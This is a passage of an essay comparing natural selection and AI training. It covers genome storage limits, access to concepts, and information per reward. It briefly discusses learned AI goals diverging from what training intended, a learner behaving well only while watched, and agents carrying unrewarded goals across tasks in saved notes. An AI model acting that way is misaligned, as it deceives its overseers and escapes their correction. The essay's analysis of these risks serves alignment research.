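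They add that a summary of what people know about nutrition would take thousands of pages. As plain text, 3,000 pages of 2,000 characters each would need about 48 million bits, or 9% of the capacity of the constrained part of the human genome. Storage capacity alone would therefore not rule out encoding such a summary in the genome.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Selection has had many generations to favour animals that eat fatty food, while an individual knows where food is today. If the individual also knew everything that selection has effectively tested, it could care about offspring alone. Rayo and Robson show that an individual without this knowledge can still, under certain conditions, make the best possible choices for its fitness if it values offspring and also puts a direct value on some actions.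 Such an individual would knowingly give up some of the offspring it expects in exchange for more food. This would still be the best choice because its expectations leave out what selection has tested.

But in both models, the individual still values offspring or success as well as food. Samuelson and Swinkels find that giving success no value would be harmful, and the best reward for the bird in the corridors still included eating. These models therefore explain more easily why an animal should want things besides fitness than why it should not want fitness at all. They assume that the brain can recognise success and attach a value to it, so they leave out the access limit.

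Ignorance could nevertheless make a desire for fitness almost useless. In the example where the true benefit averages 0.1 + 0.5*t*, the best liking for the action is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. If the animal's estimates were so poor that the true benefit averaged 0.1 + 0.01*t*, the best liking would be 10. Success is worth only 1, so the animal would always eat, whatever it believed about the consequences. If our ancestors' guesses about their distant descendants were this unreliable, caring about those descendants would have given them little selective advantage.

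## Whether small genomes explain the gap between fitness and human motives

*Have we really forsaken natural selection?* describes the usual accusation against humanity, that if people cared about spreading their genes, a period as rich as ours should be full of families with fifty children. This accusation combines a claim about behaviour, that people leave fewer descendants than they could, with a claim about motives, that fitness is not among people's main goals. But the number of descendants people leave doesn't show whether they care about fitness. A couple may have eleven children because they love children, without caring about their genes, and a couple obsessed with their genes may be infertile.

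In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares uses two thought experiments about motives. In the first, you can trade your enjoyment of beautiful scenery for a mechanical kind of reasoning that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food. In the second, your children can move their minds onto computers and leave their DNA behind. Someone who wanted only fitness would accept the trade and be horrified by the loss of the DNA. Soares expects most people to react the opposite way, even though many care a great deal about having children. He concedes that no small change to human psychology is likely to raise fitness dramatically, since selection would probably have found it already.

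### Four explanations

Pope's explanation is the one most closely tied to the bottleneck. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI* (2022), he argues that selection shaped people's reward circuits and ways of learning. These and a person's surroundings determine what the person comes to value, so evolutionary history has no further influence. A reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, so people can come to value a concept only if they have it in mind at about the time of a reward. No ancestral human had the concept of genetic fitness, so our ancestors could not have differed in how much they valued it, and selection had no variation to act on.

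The genomic bottleneck explains why people have no innate desire for fitness in the biologist's sense. It explains less well why the desire for descendants isn't stronger. People have had concepts of children, grandchildren and family lines throughout recorded history, and they presumably differed in how many descendants they wanted, so selection had some variation to act on. We therefore need another explanation for why a desire for as many grandchildren as possible did not spread to everyone.

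Yudkowsky and Soares think that selection would leave a gap even without a bottleneck, because it acts on what animals do, and many different motives lead to the same behaviour. Evan Hubinger and colleagues give an example in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Suppose that pressing a button is the only way to turn on a lamp. A learner that wants light and a learner that wants to press the button will both press it as often as they can, so a process that selects learners for turning on the lamp favours neither motive. If pursuing fitness or any of 99 of its correlates led to the same behaviour, and selection produced one of these 100 motives at random, it would produce the motive to pursue fitness only 1% of the time.

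According to *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, training tends to use whatever mechanism most easily produces more useful behaviour straight away. Yudkowsky describes the biological case in *Thou Art Godshatter*. Animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could plan as people do. An apple tasted sweet at once, but the fat it helped to store might not affect reproduction until months later. When human planning evolved, it served the existing rewards, which took a much smaller change to the brain than rebuilding it around the goal of fitness.

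Evolutionary psychologists reached a similar view without any argument about genome size. A commenter on Soares's essay credits this view to Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who in the late 1980s rejected the idea that animals are fitness maximisers. They proposed that minds have many specialised adaptations that respond to things associated with fitness, such as food, mates and kin.

Kaj Sotala, who also writes about AI and the mind, objects to treating fitness as a target. He imagines a breeder selecting moths for paleness. Of 100 moths, 36 are pale, 48 are intermediate and 16 are dark. The breeder lets all the pale ones reproduce, three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones. If each moth that reproduces passes on 100 copies of its colour genes, the pale variant leaves 45 copies for every copy it started with, and the dark variant leaves 32.5. These numbers are the fitnesses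 of the two variants. They measure how strongly the breeder selected for paleness, and it would be odd to say that the breeder was aiming for fitness.

In nature, the traits that selection favours also keep changing. Factory soot favoured dark peppered moths in England, and cleaner air later favoured pale ones again. Sotala thinks we should therefore compare people's wants with the traits that selection favoured. Those traits included wanting sex and children and caring for children, among many others, and people still have them.

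One critic replied that the moths' colours did not change arbitrarily. Each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction explain both changes, which no preference for a particular colour could do. Sotala is right that natural selection has no intentions for people to betray, but we can still ask why desires that selection favoured for their effects on reproduction now have different effects. Sotala accepts that the effects have changed, but not so much that modern behaviour is unrecognisable.

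Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that the gap between fitness and human motives is small. He estimates that humans are more than 10,000 times as numerous as a typical species of great ape. He adds that if intelligence usually made animals lose interest in reproducing, we should find the ruins of earlier intelligent species that died out this way, and we have found none. He also thinks some people, such as nobles preoccupied with their bloodlines, have always wanted something close to fitness.

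His critics answered that selection favours genes that become more common relative to others, which need not make a species numerous. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring than their neighbours will spread through the whole population, even if each additional carrier slightly reduces everyone's number of offspring and the species shrinks as a result. A gene with the opposite effects will disappear, although it would have made the species more numerous. Cannell replied that competition between groups counteracts harmful genes of this kind. One critic thought such competition was a much weaker force than selection within a species.

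The apparent size of the behavioural gap also depends on the comparison. People have reproduced far more successfully than apes, but much less than they could, since few even donate sperm or eggs. The size of the human population is weak evidence about motives, because people who love their children and have good farming and medicine will multiply whether or not they care about genes.

### The short goal

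Limited space in the genome is a poor explanation for the gap between fitness and human motives, because one goal that fits in a sentence should take up less space than a list of drives. Yudkowsky points out that a creature that wanted only to reproduce would not need a separate drive to eat if it knew that starving animals leave no young. It also would not need a drive to explore if it knew that exploring had helped its ancestors reproduce. If storage were the main constraint, we might expect evolution to produce a good planner that had a single goal and worked out how to achieve it.

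Hubinger and colleagues also argue that compression favours planners. Writing down the route through a maze with 1,000 forks, each with two paths, takes 1,000 bits, and a different maze needs a new list of turns. A short program that searches for the exit can solve both. Evolution has to specify the brain through what they call the "information funnel" of DNA, which may have favoured brains that search for good actions over brains that store them. That would help explain why people plan, but not why their plans aim at things like ice cream rather than fitness.

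Their answer to this puzzle was an early version of the access argument. The length of a goal's description depends on the terms available for defining it, so a goal that a biology textbook can define briefly can require a long description in a genome. The body has receptors for sugar and for injury, so genes can define sweetness or pain as whatever activates certain cells. No receptor responds to the number of one's genes in later generations. Nothing that early humans saw or felt let them infer that DNA existed, or how their actions affected its spread. To make them want fitness, the genome would have had to supply a model of heredity and of the many things that influence reproduction, without help from experience.

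However, the model was probably small enough to fit in the genome. Even a million bits would take up little of the constrained DNA, and at Hledík and colleagues' upper bound of 600 bits per generation, selection could add them in about 1,700 generations, or 42,000 years. Selection always acts on many traits at once, and a million bits is only a guess at the model's size. But the model would have to be hundreds of times larger before storage became the obstacle.

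The greater difficulty is that selection works in small steps. A tenth of a model of heredity is useless, just as 19 correct connections out of 20 were no better than none in Hinton and Nowlan's simulation. Hubinger and colleagues note that a brain that pursues proxies has to predict how its actions will affect things like food and safety, while a brain that pursues fitness also has to predict how food and safety will affect its fitness. The extra predictions are useless until the others work, so we should expect the proxies to evolve first.

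By then, the desire for fitness adds less. The reward-design models also suggest that a brain can save effort by valuing the proxies directly. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a child who cares only about fitness. To understand why it shouldn't stub its toe, the child would have to work out that the injury makes it very slightly less likely to reproduce twenty years later.

Even a complete inborn model would not be enough, because its idea of a descendant would have to connect to whatever the child later learned about particular people. This is the access limit again. The argument about description length therefore points to access and to the difficulty of evolving a goal in useful steps, and gives little support to the storage limit.

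### Changing one condition at a time

We can separate these causes by imagining human evolution with one condition changed and everything else the same.

Even if our ancestors' genomes had unlimited room and functional DNA needed no upkeep, the gap between fitness and human motives would remain, so a lack of storage does not explain it. Empty DNA contains no information about fitness, and selection would still have to add that information in steps that each helped their carriers. Pope would expect no change because people would still learn the concept of fitness too late or not at all, and Yudkowsky would expect none because the older rewards would still be in place. A genome that described a finished adult brain would avoid the access limit, but selection had far too little time to produce one.

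If the genome stayed as it was but every human were born with a concept of fitness, stored in the same place in every brain, Pope's account implies that the gap in motives should narrow. A mutation could then connect the concept to a reward, giving selection the variation it needs. A reader of Yudkowsky and Soares's book made the same prediction. Another reader answered that knowing about fitness does not stop anybody wanting ice cream. That is true, but people who learn about fitness at school have no inborn connection between the concept and their rewards, and selection has had only a few generations to favour one.

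Judging by the models of mistaken beliefs, such a desire would spread only if people could foresee the effects of their actions fairly well. Biologists worked out many of the causes of reproductive success only in the last century, and Yudkowsky thinks an early human who relied on this goal alone would have failed badly. The desire would more plausibly have joined hunger and lust than replaced them. It might have influenced decisions whose effects on the family were easy to see, such as when to have another child. Yudkowsky also considers a creature born with the concept of reproductive success and a library of strategies for achieving it. He thinks such a creature is possible in principle and would stop eating fatty food once it learned the food was harmful. But evolution would have had to redesign the whole system at once to produce it.

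In the next case, people have no concept of fitness but have something like a sense organ for it, which signals the brain as soon as their expected genetic contribution rises or falls. No real organ could do this, since it would have to predict the future. But if one existed, genes could easily connect it to reward, because it would be in a fixed place, like a taste receptor. *The Standard Analogy*, a fictional dialogue about AI risk, suggests why immediate feedback might matter. One character attributes much of the gap to sparse feedback, since selection only makes some genes more common and doesn't show which of a person's actions helped.

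With constant feedback from a fitness sense, people's behaviour should follow fitness closely, even in new surroundings. A second biscuit would stop being rewarding as soon as it became harmful. But people might still want things other than fitness itself. Pope notes that people do not simply want reward, since most would refuse to press a button that maximised their reward if it also killed someone they loved. People with a fitness sense would likewise come to want the things that had set it off, such as babies and loyal friends. If the sense failed when they were forty, they would presumably go on wanting those things, whether or not having them still improved their fitness. This fits well with Yudkowsky and Soares's view that selection and training produce desires for correlates of what is selected or trained for.

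Finally, suppose everyone still lived as people did 50,000 years ago. Under each explanation, behaviour should then be much closer to what fitness requires, since sweetness would still indicate ripe fruit and nobody would have invented the contraceptive pill. But the gap in motives would remain. Someone who eats fruit because it tastes good does as well as someone who eats it for the sake of their descendants, and with less thought. As with the button and the lamp, selection would not favour the second motive.

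Yudkowsky speculates that another billion years of selection might produce real fitness maximisers, like the aliens in Larry Niven and Jerry Pournelle's novel *The Mote in God's Eye*. They would have little advantage over creatures with well-adjusted drives in a world that never changed. They would do better than those creatures if conditions kept changing and they understood the changes well enough to plan for them.

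| Change | Cause removed | Gap in behaviour | Gap in motives | Who would predict this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited genome | Storage limit | Remains | Remains | Pope; Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Inborn concept of fitness | Much of the access limit | Narrows a little | Narrows | Pope |
| Constant signal of fitness | Sparse feedback | Nearly closes | Mostly remains | Those who blame sparse feedback, for behaviour; Yudkowsky and Soares, for motives |
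| Unchanging environment | Mismatch between past and present | Mostly closes | Remains | Yudkowsky and Soares; Pope |

The table omits Sotala and Cannell because they doubt that the gap between fitness and human motives is large. The predictions are informed guesses, since nobody can run these experiments on people. But only one row concerns genome size, and it is the only row with no predicted change.

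### Contraception, sweet food and adopted children

Contraception seems to fit Pope's explanation in part, but the access limit can't be the whole reason for it. Sex is rewarding whether or not it leads to pregnancy, so people who learn how to separate the two often do. But within about two weeks of conception, an embryo releases a hormone into its mother's blood. Genes could have connected this hormone to a strong reward without the brain needing a concept of pregnancy. The reward would have come too late to teach the mother much about what caused it, and it would have added few births as long as sex usually led to children. That limited benefit fits Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation better, in which selection keeps a drive that works well enough.

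Sotala doubts that contraception broke a previously intact connection between human motives and fitness. He cites fieldwork among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, in which 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers have to carry small children from camp to camp, and they have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. So people have long weighed children against other things.

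A small family may leave the most descendants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two babies born close together each have a 0.3 probability of surviving if their mother keeps both, but that a baby kept alone has a 0.8 probability. She can then expect 0.6 surviving children if she keeps both and 0.8 if she keeps one. Limiting births in a forager camp is therefore weak evidence of a gap between fitness and motives. It is stronger evidence in a rich country, where most parents could raise more children than they have.

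Selection may already be responding. In the discussion of Cannell's essay, one commenter put world fertility at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and argued that groups with more children would make up more of later generations. Another replied that differences in family size currently depend more on culture than on genes, and that culture can change much faster.

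Sweet food is a simpler case. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that our ancestors' taste for sugar and fat led them to eat healthily, but that the small difference between what they pursued and what was good for them became large once people could make Oreos. Neither storage nor access explains this, because genes easily connected taste receptors to reward. That reward persisted when the food supply changed, and a larger genome would not have encoded an aversion to Oreos, because no ancestor's survival had depended on refusing them.

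Writers disagree somewhat about how predictable this was. The economist Robin Hanson, in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), paraphrases Yudkowsky and Soares as arguing that it would have been very hard to foresee a human taste for ice cream or sucralose, a calorie-free sweetener. A character in *The Standard Analogy* thinks aliens observing early humans could have predicted that the humans' civilised descendants would care about sugar and sex and not about gene frequencies. The aliens could probably have predicted the general taste for sweetness, but not specific products such as ice cream or sucralose.

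*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* adds that sucralose may even increase people's fitness, because obesity harms health and fertility. Its false sign of calories may help someone who already eats too much.

Adoptive parents usually know that they are not closely related to their child, and they love the child anyway. They understand kinship, so a missing concept doesn't explain their love. More storage in the genome wouldn't change this, because a genome can't list in advance which children will be related to its owner, just as a nutcracker's genome can't list where the bird will hide its seeds. Genes can connect care to cues such as a baby's face and long familiarity, and an adopted child provides these as well as any other. Soares's imagined children, who leave their DNA behind, would presumably keep their parents' love for the same reason.

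The access limit matters here in a different way than in Pope's argument. The parents have a concept of genetic kinship, but their innate circuits for care do not depend on it. Selection would have favoured circuits that did only if our ancestors had often raised unrelated children to the detriment of their own. If orphans mostly went to aunts and grandparents, the cues would have worked nearly as well as a test of relatedness. Of the four imagined changes, the constant signal of fitness is most likely to weaken an adoptive parent's love, because it would register the lost fitness from the first day of caring for an unrelated child.

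## Which part of AI training corresponds to the genome

Gradient descent, which nudges each of a network's weights in the direction that reduces its error, replaces a weight *w* with

*w* − *η* × ∂*E*/∂*w*,

where ∂*E*/∂*w* is how steeply the error *E* on some examples would rise if *w* increased and everything else stayed the same, and *η* is a small number called the learning rate. With a steepness of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Training does this to every weight at once, then repeats it with new examples.

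Other parts of AI development might resemble a genome, though nothing in this procedure does. People have proposed at least four comparisons, each matching the genome to a different part. In the table, "architecture" means the arrangement of a network's layers and connections.

| Comparison | What carries information forward | What disappears at the end | What selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology itself | The genome | Most of what the animal learned | Differences in reproduction |
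| A training run is like a lifetime | Architecture, training code and reward | The trained weights, if the next model starts afresh | Engineers comparing finished runs |
| A conversation or task is like a lifetime | The trained weights | Whatever the model picked up on the way | Gradient descent, guided by error or reward |
| AI research is like evolution | Papers, code, data and expertise | Failed designs and outdated models | Researchers, customers and investors |
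| Training is like evolution and learning combined | The weights | Nothing, if somebody keeps the weights | Gradient descent, guided by error or reward |

### A training run as a lifetime

Pope compares a training run with one person's life, since both consist of a huge number of small changes to a single learner. Byrnes takes a similar view of the biology. In a reply to CuriousApe11's *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), he said it was basically correct that evolution mostly designs an algorithm for learning within a lifetime. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were closer to a rival school, including Cosmides and Tooby, that gives such learning a smaller role.

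Under this comparison, the taste for ice cream doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. Pope argues that a modern child is a fresh learner who grows up with ice cream from the start, so the child and an ancient forager are two training runs of the same design on different data. The usual account instead treats humans as one system that evolution trained on the savannah, whose behaviour went wrong when it moved to cities. Pope's objection to that use of the example is good, but developers who reuse an old reward on new data could still get a result they didn't want.

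Pope also argues that evolution's inner loop, learning within a lifetime, was vastly more powerful than its outer loop, selection across generations, and that AI development has no comparable imbalance. A brain makes perhaps a billion changes for each generation of selection, and what it learned is lost when it dies. Developers use most of their computing power on one large run rather than dividing it among millions of small ones. OpenAI predicted some of the performance of GPT-4, its 2023 language model (a network trained to predict text), from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation. Pope doubts that all the tuning together used as much computation as the final run, so he doesn't think there is much discarded learning for a later model to recover.

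Researchers have built training methods with an explicit outer and inner loop. In one method that Pope cites, the inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer one, and later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

If the training code corresponds to the genome, that genome is short. But developers also choose the training data, whereas genes have little control over what an animal will experience. Developers can put a great deal of information about what they want in the data, so a short program can produce a network that encodes it.

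### A conversation as a lifetime

In *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, Buckman treats the trained weights as the genome. Developers usually leave these weights fixed once a model is in use, but the model can still learn from the text it is given. If a user explains the rules of an invented card game, for example, the model can start playing by them. This is called in-context learning, and by itself it does not change the weights.

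Buckman thinks this comparison helps explain why AI training looks so unlike human learning. Training a language model takes several orders of magnitude more text than a person ever sees, while people can learn a skill from a handful of examples. But evolution was also slow and drew on the experience of countless ancestors, and in-context learning can also work from a handful of examples. Gradient descent can also ruin one skill while teaching another, as evolution does. One of Buckman's readers gave the example of our ancestors losing the ability to breathe under water after they left the sea.

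Buckman points out a weakness in the comparison, that large models have more weights than human DNA has nucleotides. Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, compared with about 3 billion nucleotides. A model at the start of a conversation is also much more capable than a newborn baby. These differences matter for the bottleneck because a human genome has to grow a brain that then learns its concepts, whereas the weights already contain the model's concepts before the conversation starts. The weights are more like the imaginary genome that describes a finished adult brain and so would avoid the access limit.

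### Research as evolution, and training as both

In an online discussion of Pope's views, one commenter compared evolution to the whole field of AI research, and a lifetime to the training loop. On this view, things can go wrong in two places. An AI system may come to value something other than what scores well in training, and what scores well may differ from what its creators wanted.

Another participant expected the creators to do better than evolution because they can specify what they want in much more detail. They also have foresight, which evolution lacks. And inheritance in AI research isn't one-way, because developers can train a new model on an old one's output or start from its weights.

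Zador thinks that training an artificial network does the work of both evolution and learning. He suggested that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training on labelled examples. A network that starts from random weights has to acquire both what a child learns and what the child inherits from its ancestors, so it is unfair to compare the network's ten million labelled pictures with the few that a child needs. On this view, training has no equivalent of the genome unless somebody adds one, as Shuvaev and colleagues did with their genomic network.

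As a source of motives, the training run seems to correspond most closely to a lifetime, because gradient descent changes the same network that ends up with the motives, just as learning changes an animal's own synapses. Zador's point limits this match, because a child starts with innate reward circuits and aversions and a random network has none. The developers' data and rewards therefore also have to provide what a child gets from the genome.

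### When selection follows the gradient

The comparisons between gradient descent and evolution have some mathematical support. The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut showed that, under certain conditions, mutation and selection on average change a genome in the same direction as gradient descent would.

A simple version of the argument treats the genome as a list of numbers. A parent leaves two offspring, one an exact copy and the other with a small random change *ε*, and only one of them survives. If *g* is the slope of fitness at the parent's position, the mutant's advantage is about *g* · *ε*. Suppose this gives it a probability of

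½ + ¼(*g* · *ε*)

of being the survivor. Mutations in opposite directions are equally common, so without the second term they would cancel out. Because of that term, mutations that point uphill win slightly more often. If each number mutates with variance *σ*², the average change per generation is

¼*σ*²*g*,

which points straight up the slope. Gradient descent does the same with the error, except that it goes downhill.

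Gradient descent is much more efficient than evolution because it calculates the slope directly. If the slope is 3 and mutations have a standard deviation of 0.01, evolution increases a number by 0.000075 per generation on average, while chance moves it up or down by about 0.007. The steady progress would take roughly 9,000 generations to exceed the accumulated random changes.

Sourbut lists the conditions for his result:

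- Each genome has a fixed fitness.
- The genome is a list of numbers that can vary continuously, and its length never changes.
- Mutations are equally likely in every direction.
- Mutations are extremely small.
- The population is just one parent or its two offspring.
- Individuals do not exchange genes.

He also sketched a version that allows a large population and the exchange of genes, as long as genes eventually mix throughout the population. He acknowledged that none of the conditions holds fully in nature.

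One critic objected that the result doesn't make the two processes equivalent. In ordinary training, the randomness comes from the choice of examples, so two weights that respond to the same examples tend to move together. In Sourbut's model, weights mutate independently. The critic added that any method that tries nearby points without favouring a direction should follow the slope on average, because only the slope distinguishes one direction from another. The result therefore shows less about what evolution and gradient descent have in common than it seems to.

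Learning can break the first condition, because what real animals learn can change which genes are useful. A gene for a stronger sex drive might have added many births before people learned to make contraceptives and few afterwards. Learning doesn't always have this effect. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the useful combination of connections never changed, and each genome had a fixed fitness when averaged over chance differences in learning.

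Even if the first condition holds, selection follows the slope of fitness with respect to genes, whereas gradient descent follows the slope of error with respect to the weights that carry out the computation. Sourbut notes that his models leave out learning within a lifetime. He suggests that where animals learn, the genome is more like a reward or a set of training settings than a finished mind, which is close to Pope's comparison.

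### Do the differences change the lesson?

Yudkowsky and Soares agree that gradient descent doesn't have to work through a small genome, but they don't find this reassuring. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they argue that the small genome helped make people kind. Early humans benefited from looking like good friends. A full guide to faking friendship would not fit into a handful of genes, but genes that made people actually care about their friends were a simple way to make them look like good ones. Similarly, people had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe.

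Gradient descent can store a huge number of separate conversational habits, so such shortcuts are less necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a language model to someone shut in a box who learns to predict a conversation between two aliens. That person could learn what a drunk alien tends to say without getting drunk, and what a friendly alien says without becoming friendly.

On this account, removing the bottleneck could make a mind's motives worse from a human point of view. Shuvaev and colleagues' simulated runner offers some support, since the compressed networks ran normally while many uncompressed ones learned to tumble on their heads. But gradient descent also favours simple solutions, because many settings of the weights produce the same simple behaviour and training is more likely to land on one of them. Nobody knows whether real friendliness is simpler for a network than a large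 collection of friendly habits. Yudkowsky and Soares's "wild guess" was that the language models of 2024 were huge collections of fairly shallow patterns, and they thought those of 2025 were less shallow.

Their broader lesson, that selecting for a result need not produce a mind that wants it, doesn't depend on a genome. The example of the button and the lamp doesn't involve one. Pope replies in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that developers can penalise behaviour they don't want, whereas evolution had no chance to penalise a liking for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream. But developers can do this only for behaviour they anticipate or notice.

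### Breeding dogs

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that animal breeding is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection, because people deliberately shape the training, as breeders shape their animals. He thought that humans bred to be friendly and accept correction would quite likely be so across the present range of human behaviour. He also thought that if the cleverest of these friendly humans kept supervising carefully, the breeding might not fail until human abilities were far beyond today's.

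A later essay on the forum LessWrong develops the comparison with dogs. Over about ten thousand years with people, dogs have evolved strong hormonal responses to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Most breeds seldom attack people unprovoked, and those that do were mostly bred for aggression. Breeders were selecting for good behaviour around humans, so it would be odd to call dogs a failure because they don't try to maximise their fitness. The essay concedes that an extremely intelligent dog might still prefer to replace its owners with better ones.

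A colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares answered that selection controls only the features that somebody checks. A tiger is bright orange, which does it little harm because its prey can hardly tell orange from green. Breeders selected pugs for flat faces and got breathing problems as well. An AI system, which has more ways to be strange than a dog does, could likewise pass all its tests and still be strange in ways that nobody thought to test.

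Another commenter thought this reply overlooked that networks tend towards simple solutions. The commenter added that developers can specify billions of examples of what they want, whereas no breeder could produce a dog that speaks English. The colleague doubted that anybody knows which examples to choose. By this point, they were arguing about how networks generalise from their data, and comparisons with dogs and tigers can't settle that question.

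Breeding does offer evidence about the bottleneck, however. Breeders work through a genome, as natural selection does. A dog's genome presumably contains no concept of a good companion, yet most dogs are good companions, so close supervision can evidently achieve a lot despite the bottleneck. But a more capable learner might work out what its supervisor is looking for and behave well only while being watched, which a dog can't do.

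### Reasoning and lasting memory

Comparing a conversation to a lifetime seemed strained when models answered immediately, but a reasoning model first writes out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. If developers reward only the final answer, the model does a lot of thinking for each reward, much as an animal does a lot of learning for each birth. In an online discussion of Pope's essay, one reader asked whether this made evolution a better comparison after all.

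The answer depends on what the reward changes. In one common method, the change in the weights is proportional to

(*r* − *b*) × Σ ∇ log *p*ₜ,

where *r* is the reward, *b* is the usual reward for such a problem, and *p*ₜ is the probability that the model gave to the piece of text it wrote at step *t*. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. If the answer is better than usual, training makes every step of the chain more likely in future, including steps that didn't help.

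Another participant replied that evolution can't pass on learned concepts, because what an animal learns doesn't change its genes. The participant added that a model starts each chain of thought with its trained concepts intact, including its concepts of human values. Training on chains of thought therefore doesn't have this limit, even if rewards are as infrequent as births.

*A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* calls the room an inner learner has before the outer process corrects it "slack", and suggests measuring it by the number of unsupervised computations between rewarded actions. If a model writes 50,000 pieces of text before it receives a reward, and we count each piece as one step, it has far more slack than a one-line answer allows, but 24,000 times less than the 1.2 billion brain changes Pope estimates for a human generation. One reader replied that measuring slack would not resolve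 the dispute, because people on Yudkowsky's side think even a little slack could be dangerous.

Lasting memory strengthens the comparison in a different way. An agent, a model that carries out tasks over many steps with software tools, can save notes and read them again weeks later. What it learns can then outlast the task, so its "lifetime" can be much longer than one conversation. Notes that other agents also read resemble human culture more than one individual's memory. We can't tell from the human example how much difference this will make, because researchers still disagree about whether language, imitation or new social structures allowed culture to take off, as Kulveit argues in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*.

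Notes that an agent saves also create a barrier like the one between a brain and its genes, since saving a note does not change the weights. An agent could write down a goal during one task and pursue it in the next, even though training had never rewarded or penalised that goal. Developers remove the barrier if they train the next model on the agents' notes, because what the agents learned then enters its weights.

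## Whether gradient descent is short of storage, feedback or access

Gradient descent doesn't work through a genome, but it might have similar limits. A network might have too little room for a goal, its training might supply too little information, or training might be unable to reach the concepts the goal involves. Researchers have measured the first two limits, storage and feedback, fairly directly. A result from fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, offers a test of the third, access.

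### Bits per weight

To measure how much a network can hold, we need data whose information content we know exactly. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings of 64 tokens, the units in which a language model reads and writes. They picked each token at random from 2,048 possibilities, so a token contained 11 bits and a string contained 704. A random string has no pattern, so a model can predict it only by memorising it. If a trained model gives the string a probability *P*, it has stored

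704 + log₂ *P*

bits about it. A model that has learned nothing gives the string a probability of 2⁻⁷⁰⁴ and scores zero, while a model that is certain of the string scores 704.

The models memorised small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the amount they memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per weight. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average amount memorised only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision added no storage.

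Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that models can store about 2 bits of knowledge per weight by training them on biographies of invented people. They chose details such as each person's birth date, university and employer at random, so they could calculate how many bits the facts contained. They also varied the wording, so the models had to learn the facts and not just the sentences. The models reached 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. At 100 appearances per fact, mixing in seven times as much useless text cut the amount of useful knowledge stored to a twentieth.

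*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats the two estimates as a range of 2 to 4 bits per weight, but the range may be wider, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only 0.78 using random labels. The table applies each figure to a model with 10¹² weights, assuming the figure still holds at that size, and compares the result with the 6 × 10⁹ bits that the whole human genome could hold.

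| Bits per weight | Capacity of 10¹² weights | Compared with the human genome |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 | 3.6 × 10¹² bits | 600 times |
| 2 | 2 × 10¹² bits | 330 times |
| 0.78 | 7.8 × 10¹¹ bits | 130 times |

If a goal and the circuits to pursue it took a million bits, they would use about a millionth of the model's capacity, even by the lowest estimate. More importantly, a network's weights are its wiring, so they don't have to describe something larger than themselves, as a genome does.

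A language model is short of room in another sense, because it can't memorise its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights that was trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could hold about 29 billion bits. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, estimates that typical training text contains around one bit of information per token. At that rate, the training text would contain about 500 times as much information as the model could hold. In Morris and colleagues' experiments with real text, models began to get better at predicting text they had never seen only once the training set exceeded their capacity. This may be because a model without room to store each example separately has to store what the examples have in common.

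### Bits per attempt

During pre-training, the initial training on a huge body of text, a language model predicts each token and then learns what the token really was. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token supplies at most 16 bits at the beginning and about 3 bits for most of the training. Developers then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and receives a reward. If the reward is only a pass or a fail, and the model passes with probability *p*, each attempt supplies at most

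*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. This is 1 bit if the model passes half the time, 0.47 if it passes one time in ten, and 0.08 if it passes one time in a hundred. A model that always fails learns nothing.

A longer attempt doesn't raise this limit, because the model writes the text itself and only the reward contains new information about what the developers want. If the model writes 10,000 tokens before it passes or fails, it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. For tasks that take a million tokens, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative estimates that reinforcement learning supplies roughly a millionth as much information as pre-training for the same amount of computation.

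If rewards supply so little information, a model should need to change very few weights to absorb it. Thinking Machines Lab tested this prediction with low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small adapter. For each table of weights *W*, the adapter consists of two thin tables, *A* and *B*, and the model uses

*W* + *BA*

in place of *W*. The rank is the number of columns in *B*, which is also the number of rows in *A*. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16.8 million weights, but a rank-1 adapter for it has only 8,192.

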